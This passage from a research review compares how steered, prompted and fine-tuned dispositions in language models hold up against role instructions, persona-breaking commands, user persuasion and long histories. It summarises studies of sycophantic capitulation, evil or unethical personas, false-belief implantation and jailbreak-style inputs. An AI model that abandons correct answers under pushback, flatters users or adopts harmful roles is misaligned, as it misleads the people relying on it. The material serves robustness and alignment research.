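This is probably because the vector represents whatever the current persona favours. The probe's scores support this. Under the default persona, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless tasks on the same topics, but under the evil persona it scored them 1.15 points higher. A separate model that represented only the text of the conversation did not show this reversal.

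If a developer steered Ana's adviser with a vector like this, the steering might work well until she changed the role. The vector pushes the model toward whatever its persona favours, so it would make a cautious adviser more cautious but could lead a bold trader to make larger bets. Steering one option up and the other down would avoid this, but the developer would have to know in advance which words described the cautious option, and Ana can bring up any investment.

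A vector made by contrasting cautious answers with reckless ones might keep its meaning better, because it starts from a particular behaviour, but Gilg and colleagues did not test one. They also set personas with direct instructions, and a user who argues for a role over several turns might change the model less completely. However, Bigelow and colleagues shifted a persona without such instructions, using only examples in the conversation.

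### Moral dispositions

In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained Gemma-2-27B on repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Training rewarded replies that another model scored highly for moral reasoning. To oppose this training, a quarter of the episodes included an instruction to adopt a role that would undermine ethical behaviour.

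Singh then gave the model 205 short stories about matters such as corruption and whistleblowing and had it choose one of four actions. Each action had a rating from 0 to 1 for harm, deception, selfishness and similar faults, with lower being better. Singh used five kinds of role instruction in the system message to try to make the model choose worse actions. One was to play a fictional character, and the others used framings such as a claim to expert authority.

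To test whether steering could replace the training, Singh averaged the difference between the trained and untrained models' activations at one layer, using prompts with role instructions. The scores below are for the untrained model with this vector added at every token.

| Situation | Untrained | Untrained with vector | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role instruction | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.045 |
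| Fictional character | 0.280 | 0.198 | 0.167 |
| Other four roles, average | 0.224 | 0.092 | 0.052 |

Across all five roles, the instructions raised the untrained model's score by 0.173. The vector reduced that rise to 0.054 and training reduced it to 0.030, so the vector's reduction was 83% as large as training's.

The vector also reproduced most of the benefit of training under fictional roles, about 82% when calculated in the same way as the 83%. Singh presents fiction as the exception, with a recovery of only 29%, but that figure is the fall in the raw score, from 0.280 to 0.198. The equivalent falls for the other roles were 51% to 72%. The training itself worked less well for fiction than for the other roles. A generic fictional role had almost no effect on the trained model, but well-known characters still led it to choose noticeably worse actions.

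To look for the cause, Singh switched off 160 of the trained model's attention heads, one at a time, while the model played the fictional role. Switching off any one of 38 heads made the model's choices more ethical, and switching off any one of 25 others made them less ethical. This suggests that some parts of the model strengthen the role's effect while others weaken it, and a single vector cannot adjust them separately.

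As a side effect, accuracy on a separate test of moral judgment fell from 78% to 74.5% with the vector and to about 68% with training. Doubling the steering strength made the model even more resistant to the role instructions but made its ordinary choices worse. At eight times the chosen strength, the role instructions had no effect on the score because none of the 205 outputs contained a readable choice.

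A written safety instruction did much less. In a smaller test with 30 stories, placing it before the fictional role lowered the untrained model's score only from 0.265 to 0.252. Placing it before a role instruction that directly ordered the model to ignore ethics raised the score from 0.201 to 0.270.

These results don't show how well the vector would work against a persistent user, because each test was a single reply and the pressure came from the system message. Singh considers the system message the strongest place for a role instruction, so the same words might have less effect coming from a user, though repeating them could increase it. The method still requires a trained model, because the vector is taken from one. Singh also chose the best strength using the same stories as the final scores, which may make the result look slightly better than it would on new stories.

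Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tested persuasion directly, but their comparison does not show whether steering helps a model resist it. They had models reason about moral questions in four steps, and a grader judged which ethical theory, such as one based on duties or consequences, dominated each step. They then took 40 chains of reasoning from Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, half of which kept to one theory throughout and half of which switched between theories. They challenged each chain with three kinds of persuasion, for 120 challenges in all.

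The models said they had at least modified their judgment after 88.3% of challenges to reasoning that switched and 68.3% of challenges to reasoning that was consistent. Arguments about consequences accounted for most of the gap, with rates of 80% and 40%. Appeals to authority almost always worked, with rates of 100% and 95%.

The models may have been firmer because they were already sure of their answers, rather than because they reasoned consistently. A model might reason more consistently about questions it is sure of, and Huang and Zhang's results suggest that it would also hold its position better on those questions. The 120 challenges are also weaker evidence than 120 independent ones would be, because each chain of reasoning contributes three of them.

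In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues steered both models with a vector made by contrasting consistent reasoning with reasoning that switched, then measured accuracy on moral questions. Without steering, Qwen was 2.8 percentage points more accurate when its reasoning was consistent than when it switched. With steering, the gap was 4.0 points. On Llama, consistent reasoning led by 1.3 points without steering and trailed by 0.2 with it. Only the steered models ran in compressed form, so the vector may not explain all of the change. Together, the two experiments do not show that steering toward consistent reasoning makes a model harder to persuade.

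For honesty, the closest test sets steering against an opposing system prompt instead of a user.

### Style as a stand-in for values

Tests of style last longer than most tests of values, and they can show whether a steered trait persists despite conflicting text. Liu and colleagues ran two such tests with their 204 conversations, comparing a system prompt, contrastive activation addition and their stored reminder, which the model reads through attention.

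In one test, the conversation followed a history in which the assistant had written 8,000 to 24,000 tokens in the opposite style. Each method then had to keep up the intended style, and GPT-4o-mini scored how well that style persisted on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives the results on Llama-3.1-8B for two of the six styles.

| Style and length of history | No control | Prompt | Vector | Stored reminder |
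|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, 8,000 tokens | 7.36 | 8.39 | 7.84 | 7.46 |
| Cautious, 24,000 tokens | 7.47 | 8.22 | 7.98 | 7.87 |
| Dismissive, 8,000 tokens | 1.00 | 7.62 | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Dismissive, 24,000 tokens | 1.03 | 8.45 | 1.21 | 3.92 |

With the vector, the model stayed cautious despite a long history of the opposite style, but it was almost as cautious with no control, so most of that caution was the model's default behavior. The dismissive style is a harder test because it goes against the model's usual manner. On that style, the prompt worked well, the vector had almost no effect, and the stored reminder fell in between. Averaged over all six styles with the longest history, the prompt scored 7.9, the stored reminder 6.8, the vector 6.6 and no control 6.2.

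On Qwen3-30B, the prompt could not produce the dismissive style either, scoring 1.61 with the shortest history and 1.00, the lowest possible score, with the longest. Liu and colleagues report that every method weakened on this model as the history grew, and that the stored reminder weakened least. However, the stored reminder made replies less useful, partly because dismissive replies are seldom helpful. But on Llama, its replies scored lower for quality than the prompt's even though they were less dismissive.

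The other test measured how well the model changed style partway through a conversation, which is nearly the opposite of resistance. The user asked for the change, for example by telling the assistant to be "more anxious, worried, and uncertain from here on". Liu and colleagues then updated the stored reminder to match but left the initial prompt unchanged. A high score therefore shows that a developer can update the control during a conversation. The same score would indicate failure if the developer had wanted the old style to survive the request.

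Much of the change came from the model doing what the user asked. On Llama, the later replies favoured the new style by 1.11 points even with no control, which is more than two-thirds of the best method's score. On Qwen, Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the prompt when the user made the request. In 16-turn conversations that went from dismissive to anxious, this worked best, scoring 4.17 compared with 2.74 for the stored reminder and 1.65 for the vector.

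### Taking a vector into a new context

Researchers usually build and tune steering vectors on calm questions, and a user's objection is a different kind of input. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested whether vectors keep their effect when the task changes, though not when a user objects. They made 36 vectors for writing traits, such as a formal tone or the use of rhyme, from answers to short general questions. They tuned each vector on similar questions, then used it to steer Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as the models wrote summaries and emails.

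Many traits became much weaker in the new tasks, especially in summaries, and a few became stronger. Different graders scored the two settings on different scales, so grading may explain part of the change. Even on the original questions, some vectors worked far better than others. Traits that affect a whole text, such as a formal tone, were among the most reliable, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the least. Caution is probably one of the more reliable traits too, because it can affect every part of a reply.

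Subbiah and colleagues also combined up to four vectors at once. With all four methods they tried, the traits became much weaker as they added vectors. If a developer combined a vector for caution with one like Lee's for holding a position, each might weaken the other.

The unreliable transfer also complicates any test of pushback. If a steered adviser becomes less cautious after an angry message, it may have given way to Ana's demand, or the vector may work less well on replies to angry messages. To help tell these apart, Ana could complain just as angrily about a delayed bank transfer in some control conversations, then ask again about the chipmaker. If the adviser lost its caution there too, her disagreement with its advice would not be the cause.

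### The experiments compared

| Value or trait | Study | Opposing force | Turns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or self-direction, universalism or power | Liscio and colleagues | Simulated user who favours the other value | 10 | The value the model already favoured won in 39 of 48 cases; some vectors garbled the text |
| Risk preference | Zhu and colleagues | None | 1 | Steering changed choices between gambles |
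| Preferences between tasks | Gilg and colleagues | Persona set by a prompt | 1 | Choices moved from about 5% to 95%, but open-ended replies could amplify the persona |
| Ethical choices | Singh | Role instruction in the system message | 1 | The vector gave 83% of the benefit of training |
| Moral judgments | Huang and colleagues | Persuasive message | 1 challenge | Switching reasoning gave way more often than consistent reasoning; no comparison of steered and unsteered models |
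| Conversational style | Liu and colleagues | Long history in the opposite style | 8–24 | The prompt lasted best on Llama and the stored reminder on Qwen |
| Conversational style | Liu and colleagues | None; the user requests the new style | 8–24 | The controls could be updated, which does not show resistance |
| Writing style | Subbiah and colleagues | None; the task changes | 1 | Many traits weakened and a few strengthened |

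## Which gives way sooner: a steered, a prompted or a fine-tuned disposition?

Which disposition gives way first depends on the kind of pressure. When an instruction tells a model to drop its persona, prompted dispositions usually give way first and fine-tuned ones resist best on average, while steered ones resist well in some models and poorly in others. When a user argues, researchers have mostly compared prompted dispositions with fine-tuned ones, and which of the two resists better varies by model.

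### Telling the model to drop the persona

The closest comparison of all three methods is by Maiya and colleagues, who gave eleven personas to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Each persona had a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter" for the humorous persona. The prompted version of each model had the constitution in its system prompt. For the steered version, they sampled replies to "please talk about anything" with and without that prompt, found the main direction in which the activations differed, and added it across the middle three-quarters of the layers.

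The fine-tuned version was trained in two stages. The first, called distillation, used direct preference optimization to make the model prefer a teacher model's in-character replies to its own ordinary ones. The second trained the model on 12,000 texts it had written in character, such as letters to its former self and conversations with a copy of itself.

Each version then answered 500 everyday prompts eight times, each time with a different instruction added to the prompt. One instruction was "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." Another asked for the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A classifier trained on replies written without these instructions predicted which of the eleven personas each reply expressed. If a sarcastic model went back to sounding like a standard assistant, the classifier would usually misclassify its replies.

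The prompted personas broke most easily, often turning into a generic assistant. The steered personas held up much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. The fine-tuned personas held up best on average across the three models, and they did better with the second stage of training than with distillation alone.

The eight instructions put the prompted version at a disadvantage, though. One told the model to ignore any previous instructions about style, and only the prompted version had any. At least four asked the model to be natural or to be itself. Training changes what is natural for a model, so a fine-tuned model can obey by staying in character, while a prompted model can obey by dropping the persona. In the log-odds account, training moves the bias b, while a prompt adds an offset s that another sentence can cancel.

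A separate test supports this reading. Maiya and colleagues repeatedly asked each model to choose one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, and adopt it without saying which. They used these choices to rank about 150 traits for each model. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three were trained on the loving persona. Training had changed which traits the models picked when left to decide.

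Ana could apply this kind of pressure by telling her adviser to stop playing the nervous banker and talk normally. If she argues instead that shares beat cash over several decades, she is disputing the advice rather than the character, and we can't tell from the experiment which version would hold. We can also learn little from it about values in particular, because only three of the eleven personas (one devoted to human flourishing, one loving and one malicious) are mainly about values, and the scores are averages over all eleven.

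Steering may have done poorly on Qwen because of the strength chosen for it. Maiya and colleagues set the strength by trial and error, settling on 0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. If 4 was a little too weak or too strong, steering would have looked less robust on Qwen than it can be.

### Staying in character and making sense

The classifier detects a persona but does not check whether a reply makes sense. When a user suggested that vaccines were mostly a way for doctors to make money, Llama, steered toward sarcasm, called them "A SCIENTIFIC MASTERPIECE OF GENIUS" and then produced a very long chain of hyphenated words. Such a reply is easy to identify as sarcastic, so exaggeration could have raised the steered version's score.

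Maiya and colleagues therefore had another model, GLM 4.5 Air, pick the more coherent reply from each pair. The table shows how often it picked the fine-tuned model's reply.

| Fine-tuned version against | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted version | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Steered version | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

The fine-tuned version clearly beat the steered one on all three models. It also easily beat the prompted version on Llama and Qwen, but the two were about even on Gemma. GLM 4.5 Air was also the teacher in the first stage of training, so its judgements may have favoured writing that resembled its own. The researchers did not compare prompting with steering directly, but on Llama the steered version lost to the fine-tuned one less often than the prompted version did. This suggests that steering does not always reduce coherence more than prompting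 does.

In a third test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, the user said "Tell me more," and a fine-tuned version wrote the second reply. The user doesn't object to anything, but the first reply is an example of ordinary assistant behaviour and pulls the fine-tuned model toward it. The scores below are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the classifier identifies most of a persona's replies and rarely mislabels other replies as that persona's.

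| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Maiya and colleagues left steering out of this test, so it cannot rank the methods. But it shows that two dispositions fine-tuned from the same constitution can differ a good deal in how well they hold up.

In most other tests that used opposing text in a single turn, prompts were the weakest. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, turned a written safety instruction into a steering vector by comparing Gemma-2-9B's activations with and without the instruction. On inputs designed to get around the model's safeguards, the vector kept more replies safe than the instruction did. The vector was derived from the same wording, so wording can't explain the difference, but the vector may have been stronger. In Singh's study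 too, a written safety instruction had far less effect than training or a vector. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, found that control built into a model during pretraining kept more of its effect under opposing pressure than prompts or later training did.

### Arguing with prompted and fine-tuned models

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how well prompted and fine-tuned beliefs held up against an opponent who argued with the model. They gave Llama 3.3 70B one false belief at a time, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F. The 24 beliefs ranged from plausible news to blatant errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. The prompted version had a system prompt asserting the belief, the most convincing of 20 the researchers tried. The fine-tuned version was trained on 40,000 invented documents, including news articles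 and textbooks, that treated the belief as true.

In ordinary tasks, the prompted and fine-tuned versions both acted on most of the false beliefs. When asked to write code for a smart oven, for example, a model might set the temperature to 450°F. When Claude 4 Sonnet then spent four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing that the belief was false, the prompted version often abandoned it. The fine-tuned version usually kept the belief and often tried to convince Claude of it, citing details from the invented documents. It was less firm when the belief was blatantly false.

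The fine-tuned version also became only slightly less likely to assert the belief when given an instruction to answer from common sense that began "You were just finetuned on something false". The prompted version changed much more. The instruction named fine-tuning as the problem, so the fine-tuned version had no advantage like the one in the persona test.

Changing a model's weights is not enough to make a belief hold up under pressure, because a third method, which edited selected weights, also failed. It made narrow edits, one sentence at a time, whereas the fine-tuning documents supplied many supporting details. This may be why the fine-tuned model could defend its belief instead of just repeating it. A cautious adviser might likewise hold out longer if its training covered the reasons for diversifying as well as the recommendation to diversify.

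These were beliefs rather than values, and the opponent was right. A model that gave up the 450°F belief was correcting a mistake, so the fine-tuned version's firmness was also a failure to respond to good arguments.

Fine-tuning did much worse in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), by the same researchers who tested persuasion on chains of moral reasoning. They asked six models yes/no questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether a text was hateful. A user then argued for the wrong answer over four turns, using repetition, logic, emotion or claims of credibility. As in DuET-PD, the researchers checked the model's answer outside the conversation after each turn.

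The study compared an untreated model, a model whose system prompt told it to keep correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments, and a model fine-tuned on 400 examples of recognising and resisting persuasion. The examples came from questions on which that model had already given way under some conditions. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

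| Model | Untreated | Prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

Fine-tuning did best on the first three models, but by at most about 7 points. On Qwen 2.5 7B, neither method helped much. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt tripled the score, while fine-tuning left it almost unchanged. When Huang and colleagues also made the models rate their confidence with each answer, the prompt beat fine-tuning on four of the six models.

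The result for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, is even worse than it looks, because the formula counts questions the model got wrong from the start as ones on which it did not give way. After fine-tuning, the model got about 8% of its first answers wrong, which could account for most of its 11.5%.

Both studies used Llama 3.3 70B, so the choice of model doesn't explain the failure. After training on 40,000 documents about one belief, the model defended that belief for four turns. After training on 400 examples of resistance, it gave way as readily as before. Slocum and colleagues also taught the model a particular belief, while Huang and colleagues tried to teach it a general habit of resisting persuasion. Llama models can learn that habit, since Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep nearly all its correct answers to safety questions.

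A developer who fine-tunes an adviser on a few hundred cautious conversations should therefore not assume that its caution will last longer under pushback than caution prompted by a single sentence. Prompts may also work better on recent models, as Pulipaka and colleagues' accuracy-first prompt did. But none of these experiments included a steered model, so they can't show whether a steered disposition gives way before or after the other two.

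### Fine-tuning and the passage of turns

Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, measured drift in models playing the participants in simulated appeals court hearings, school board meetings and meetings of a district council committee. Every model had a system prompt with a description of the person it played, examples of their speech and figures such as how often they asked questions. Some models had also been trained on transcripts of real meetings. The researchers compared how accurately a classifier identified the speaker in the first and last tenth of each meeting.

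| Model | Change with a prompt only | Change with a prompt and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −18 points | −5 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −10 points | +10 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4 points | −9 points |

Fine-tuning reduced or reversed the decline in GPT-OSS and Qwen but not in Llama, which had been fairly stable with a prompt alone. These estimates are uncertain because each is an average over only three kinds of meeting. The standard error for Qwen with a prompt alone is 13 points. In a second version, where the transcripts labelled what each remark did, such as proposing a motion, fine-tuning again helped GPT-OSS and Qwen, and Llama again changed little with or without it. Fine-tuning had no consistent advantage on another measure, whether a remark could pass as the target person's.

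Merrill and Srivastava suggest that a fine-tuned persona might become clearer over time because they had trained the models to continue existing dialogue, and the later parts of a meeting looked more like the training examples than the opening did. Training on single questions and answers might not have the same benefit. Multi-turn training also steadied *DIAL*'s steering adapter, which is consistent with this explanation.

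The fine-tuned models also depended less on their system prompts, because they had already learned much of each person's manner. Without the description of the person, the other models were much harder to identify and often produced generic summaries. Participants in these meetings may disagree about a motion, but nobody tries to talk a model out of its persona, so this is evidence about drift, not pushback.

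### Starting stronger and lasting longer

A prompt often brings out a trait more strongly than a steering vector does in the model's first reply. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared the two on Llama 3.1 8B across 50 behaviours, using single replies with no pushback. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Prompt | Vector |
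|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Persona types, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

The steering vectors matched or slightly beat the prompts on general tendencies but did much worse on identities that require specific knowledge. Adding a vector can make a model sound more anxious, but it can't easily supply the details of Marie Curie's life. Caution is closer to a personality trait, so a steered adviser might start out about as cautious as a prompted one.

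A steered model's advice might be harder to use, however. Across all behaviours, steered replies averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence and 44 for relevance to the question, while prompted replies scored about 88 and 80. Bas and Novak added each vector at a single layer, which may explain part of the gap. Prompts often start with a lead over steering, but not always. In *Steer Like the LLM*, the best methods that steered at every layer produced stronger traits than a prompt did in all three models tested. A simpler version with constant steering did so in two of the three.

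How strongly a disposition starts and how much each objection weakens it are separate quantities. In the log-odds account, suppose that each objection subtracts the same amount, c, from a starting level L₀. The disposition gives way once

t > L₀ / c

where t is the number of objections. In an invented case, a prompted adviser starts at 3, which is a 95% chance of cautious advice, and loses 0.8 with each objection. A steered adviser starts at 1, or 73%, and loses 0.3. After four objections, both are at −0.2 and more likely than not to recommend the chipmaker. The prompted adviser started stronger and the steered one lost less each time, but they have the same turn of flip.

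The steered adviser would hold out until the eleventh objection if the developer could raise its starting level to 3 without making its replies incoherent or changing how much it loses. Whether the developer can do this depends on the model and the vector.

The prompted adviser is more likely than the steered one to give cautious advice after each of the first three objections, although a comparison of only how much caution each lost would favor the steered one. If most users object once or twice, the prompt is the better choice for the developer, regardless of how the two advisers compare after the eleventh objection.

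The experiment by Slocum and colleagues separates a disposition's initial strength from its resistance to argument better than most. Prompting and fine-tuning both started well in ordinary tasks and differed only when the opponent argued. The persona test is harder to interpret because its main results are about what remained under the instructions, and the researchers matched the steered versions only by hand.

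### The order for each kind of pressure

| Pressure | What the evidence supports | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to drop the persona | Fine-tuned dispositions hold best on average and prompted ones usually break first; steered ones vary by model | Some instructions let a fine-tuned model obey by staying in character |
| A user who argues | Extensive fine-tuning can outlast a prompt, but light fine-tuning may not; steering has no reliable place in the order | Most tests concern facts |
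| The passage of turns | Steering lasts about as long as a prompt, or longer if the prompt appears only once; fine-tuning helps in some models | The traits are mostly roles and topics |

A steered disposition holds up better than a prompted one against opposing instructions, but not against every kind of opposing text. On Llama, a system prompt held up better than a constant vector against the long conversation histories that Liu and colleagues used. This may be because a history of friendly replies contains no instruction to ignore a persona prompt, whereas an instruction to stop role-playing directly opposes it. The vector may also have been too weak from the start.

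How fine-tuning ranks against steering and prompting on drift depends on what the training teaches. *DIAL*'s LoRA version, which was trained to follow a line of text, faded as quickly as a prompt.

The gap in the evidence matters most for user pushback, where Liscio and colleagues compared steering with prompts but not with fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-70B, the one model whose replies stayed mostly readable under the security vector, the user moved the steered version at least as much as the prompted one. This evidence is thin, but it gives no sign that steering's advantage against instructions to drop a persona carries over to pushback from a user like Ana.

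## Can steering make a model firmer without making it ignore good arguments?

Steering can make a model give in less to pushback, but it often also makes the model less likely to accept corrections. The method that has best avoided this side effect reduces the influence of a user's insistence and increases the influence of any evidence. Researchers have tested this method only on factual questions.

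The vectors in earlier sections mostly represented particular values or traits. A developer could instead steer the model against giving way to objections, as Lee did. A single vector might then protect any value the model already has, including one set by a prompt or by training.

In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues made an early vector of this kind for sycophancy, one of the behaviours they steered in Llama 2. Buchan (2026) points out in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* that researchers in 2023 and 2024 typically counted such a vector as a success if the model agreed less often with the user's stated opinions. This measure doesn't show whether the model would keep its answer after an objection, or whether it would still agree with a user who was right. In most of the newer experiments, the user does push back after the model answers, but only once, and nearly all the questions are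 factual.

### Is there a direction for giving way?

To make a model give way less under pushback, steering needs a direction in the model's activations that controls this behavior, and researchers disagree about whether one exists. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found one that worked, but only in a small part of the model. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions that invite common misconceptions, then replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained probes to distinguish conversations in which the model abandoned a correct answer from those in which it kept one, and used the probes' directions as steering vectors.

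They did this separately for the residual stream, the feed-forward part of each layer (which processes each token on its own) and individual attention heads. Each layer has several heads, and each head draws on earlier tokens in its own way. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that the models abandoned.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.7 | 51.7 |
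| System prompt to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Steering the residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Steering the feed-forward part | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Steering selected attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |

The probes on Gemma's residual stream were up to 99.6% accurate, but steering there had no useful effect, so a direction can be useful for detecting what a model is doing even if steering along it doesn't control the model.

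The percentages imply a test of 164 questions, about half of which each model answered correctly at first. By that count, Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with the heads steered, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama abandoned 44 of 85 without steering and 21 of 84 with it. That drop is far too large to be chance, though steering in a random direction achieved about a third of it. The benefit was smaller on other sets of questions. On one, steering lowered Llama's rate of abandoned answers from 63.9% to 58.8%, about the same as the system prompt did.

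The same arithmetic suggests the steered models could still change their answers. After the user expressed doubt, Gemma corrected about 29 of its 74 wrong first answers with steering and 19 of 78 without it. Llama corrected 18 of 80 with steering and 20 of 79 without it. But the user gave no evidence, so these corrections don't show how the models would respond to a good argument.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, reached a very different conclusion. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then objected to the answers by expressing doubt without giving a reason, claiming to be an expert, getting upset, or saying that everyone else disagreed. When the first answer was right, Qwen switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases and Llama in 43.1%.

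Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction by recording the residual stream just before the second answer and contrasting, within each question, cases where the model gave way with cases where it held firm. They scored the direction by how often it ranked a random case of giving way above a random case of holding firm. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

In an early sample of 52 cases from Qwen, the direction scored 0.81, but it was tested on the same cases used to find it. Each activation in this model contains 1,536 numbers. With that many numbers and only 52 cases, a direction can separate almost any two groups, even ones chosen at random.

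Held-out testing avoids this problem by finding the direction from some cases and scoring it only on the others. Here, the researchers had to hold out whole questions, because the four conversations about each question share nearly all their text. A direction found from three of them could score well on the fourth just by capturing their shared topic. With whole questions held out, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.53.

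With all the data, the scores were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama. Aamir and Bin Adil had decided in advance that a usable direction would need to score at least 0.70. They also shuffled the labels to estimate how high a score chance alone could produce, which was about 0.57 for Qwen and 0.58 for Llama. As a control, they used the same method to tell conversations with an objection from those without one, and it scored 1.0 in both models. This shows that the method can find a direction when there is one, but the control was an easy task because an objection also makes the conversation longer.

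These results conflict less than they seem to. The paired examples that Genadi and colleagues show are identical until the model's second answer, so their probes were probably detecting an answer the model had already started to write. Aamir and Bin Adil tried to predict the answer before it began, which is harder. They also used smaller models and examined only the residual stream, where Genadi and colleagues had little success with steering. Aamir and Bin Adil did no steering, because they had planned to steer only if the direction passed their test. Lee's vector for keeping an answer worked in Qwen3-4B but not in OLMo-2 7B, so whether a usable direction exists may also depend on the model.

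### Different objections, different mechanisms

A single vector may also fail because models process different objections in different ways. In the trivia test, Qwen gave way more often to bare doubt (49.7% of cases) than to an upset user (37.7%). Llama gave way more often to an upset user (52.4%, compared with 37.8% for bare doubt). Both differences were statistically significant. Llama also withdrew its answer without giving another more often than Qwen did (8.2% of cases, compared with 1.4%).

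Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied the internal workings of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They ran each question with and without a sentence in which the user endorsed a wrong answer. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If this made the right answer more likely, that head had helped the opinion influence the model's answer.

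In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to affect the last token's activation around layer 12, while the model retrieved its answer only from layer 17 onward. A small set of early heads carried the opinion. Disabling those heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

Largely the same heads carried the opinion when the user described the wrong answer without naming it or proposed it only after the model had answered. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer. This fits Huang and Zhang's finding that a model's response to opposing opinions barely predicts its response to disputes that offer no alternative. A vector built from doubt without an alternative may not help when Ana insists on the chipmaker.

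The grading method can also distort these comparisons. Aamir and Bin Adil give the example of the reply "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus," which a grader that searches for the word "Mars" would count as correct. Compared with a language model that judged the final answer, word matching underestimated the rate at which models gave way, by about 18 percentage points on Qwen and 24 on Llama. If steering made a model mention its old answer more often while still abandoning it, a word-matching grader would score the model as firmer.

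### Sceptical personas and shallow agreement

A developer may not need a vector made specifically for sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used vectors from an existing library of roles to steer Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B toward a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate. Each test question stated the user's philosophical opinion and asked the model to choose between two answers, one of which matched that opinion. They measured how much steering changed the log-odds of the matching answer and compared this with the change from a purpose-built sycophancy vector.

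On average, the three role vectors achieved 68% of the purpose-built vector's reduction in sycophancy on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. The Qwen result is weaker evidence, because random vectors of the same size also reduced sycophancy on that model, with an average effect of −0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.91. The role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average, and the purpose-built vector did not clearly stand out from the random ones either. Part of the effect on Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction. On Gemma, the role vectors stood out more clearly, at 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average.

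A role's name was also an unreliable guide to its effect. Steering Gemma toward two critical roles, the scientist and the contrarian, reduced its sycophancy, but Qwen became less sycophantic only when steered away from them.

To check whether a sceptical persona would simply disagree with everything, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones. With the skeptic or judge vector, its replies contained the correct fact all 16 times, as they did without steering. With the devil's advocate vector, three replies were too unclear to grade. These results are reassuring, but 16 claims are too few to detect a modest loss of accuracy. The user never objected to an answer in either test, so the vectors' effect on how the model responds to pushback remains unknown.

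Buchan tested for indiscriminate disagreement more thoroughly. For each of 25 topics, the user stated one position in some conversations and the opposite in others, and asked whether Llama-3-8B agreed. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is going along with the user. Llama-3-8B agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but disagreed when the user said the reverse, so its agreement reflected a view of its own rather than sycophancy.

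Buchan made a steering vector by contrasting disagreement with agreement. Without steering, the model agreed with the user about 93% of the time on topics where it accepted both positions, and about 96% of the time on correct statements of established fact. Steering cut agreement by 89% on those topics and by 14% on the facts. It mainly reduced shallow agreement, but it also made the model less likely to affirm that the Earth is round.

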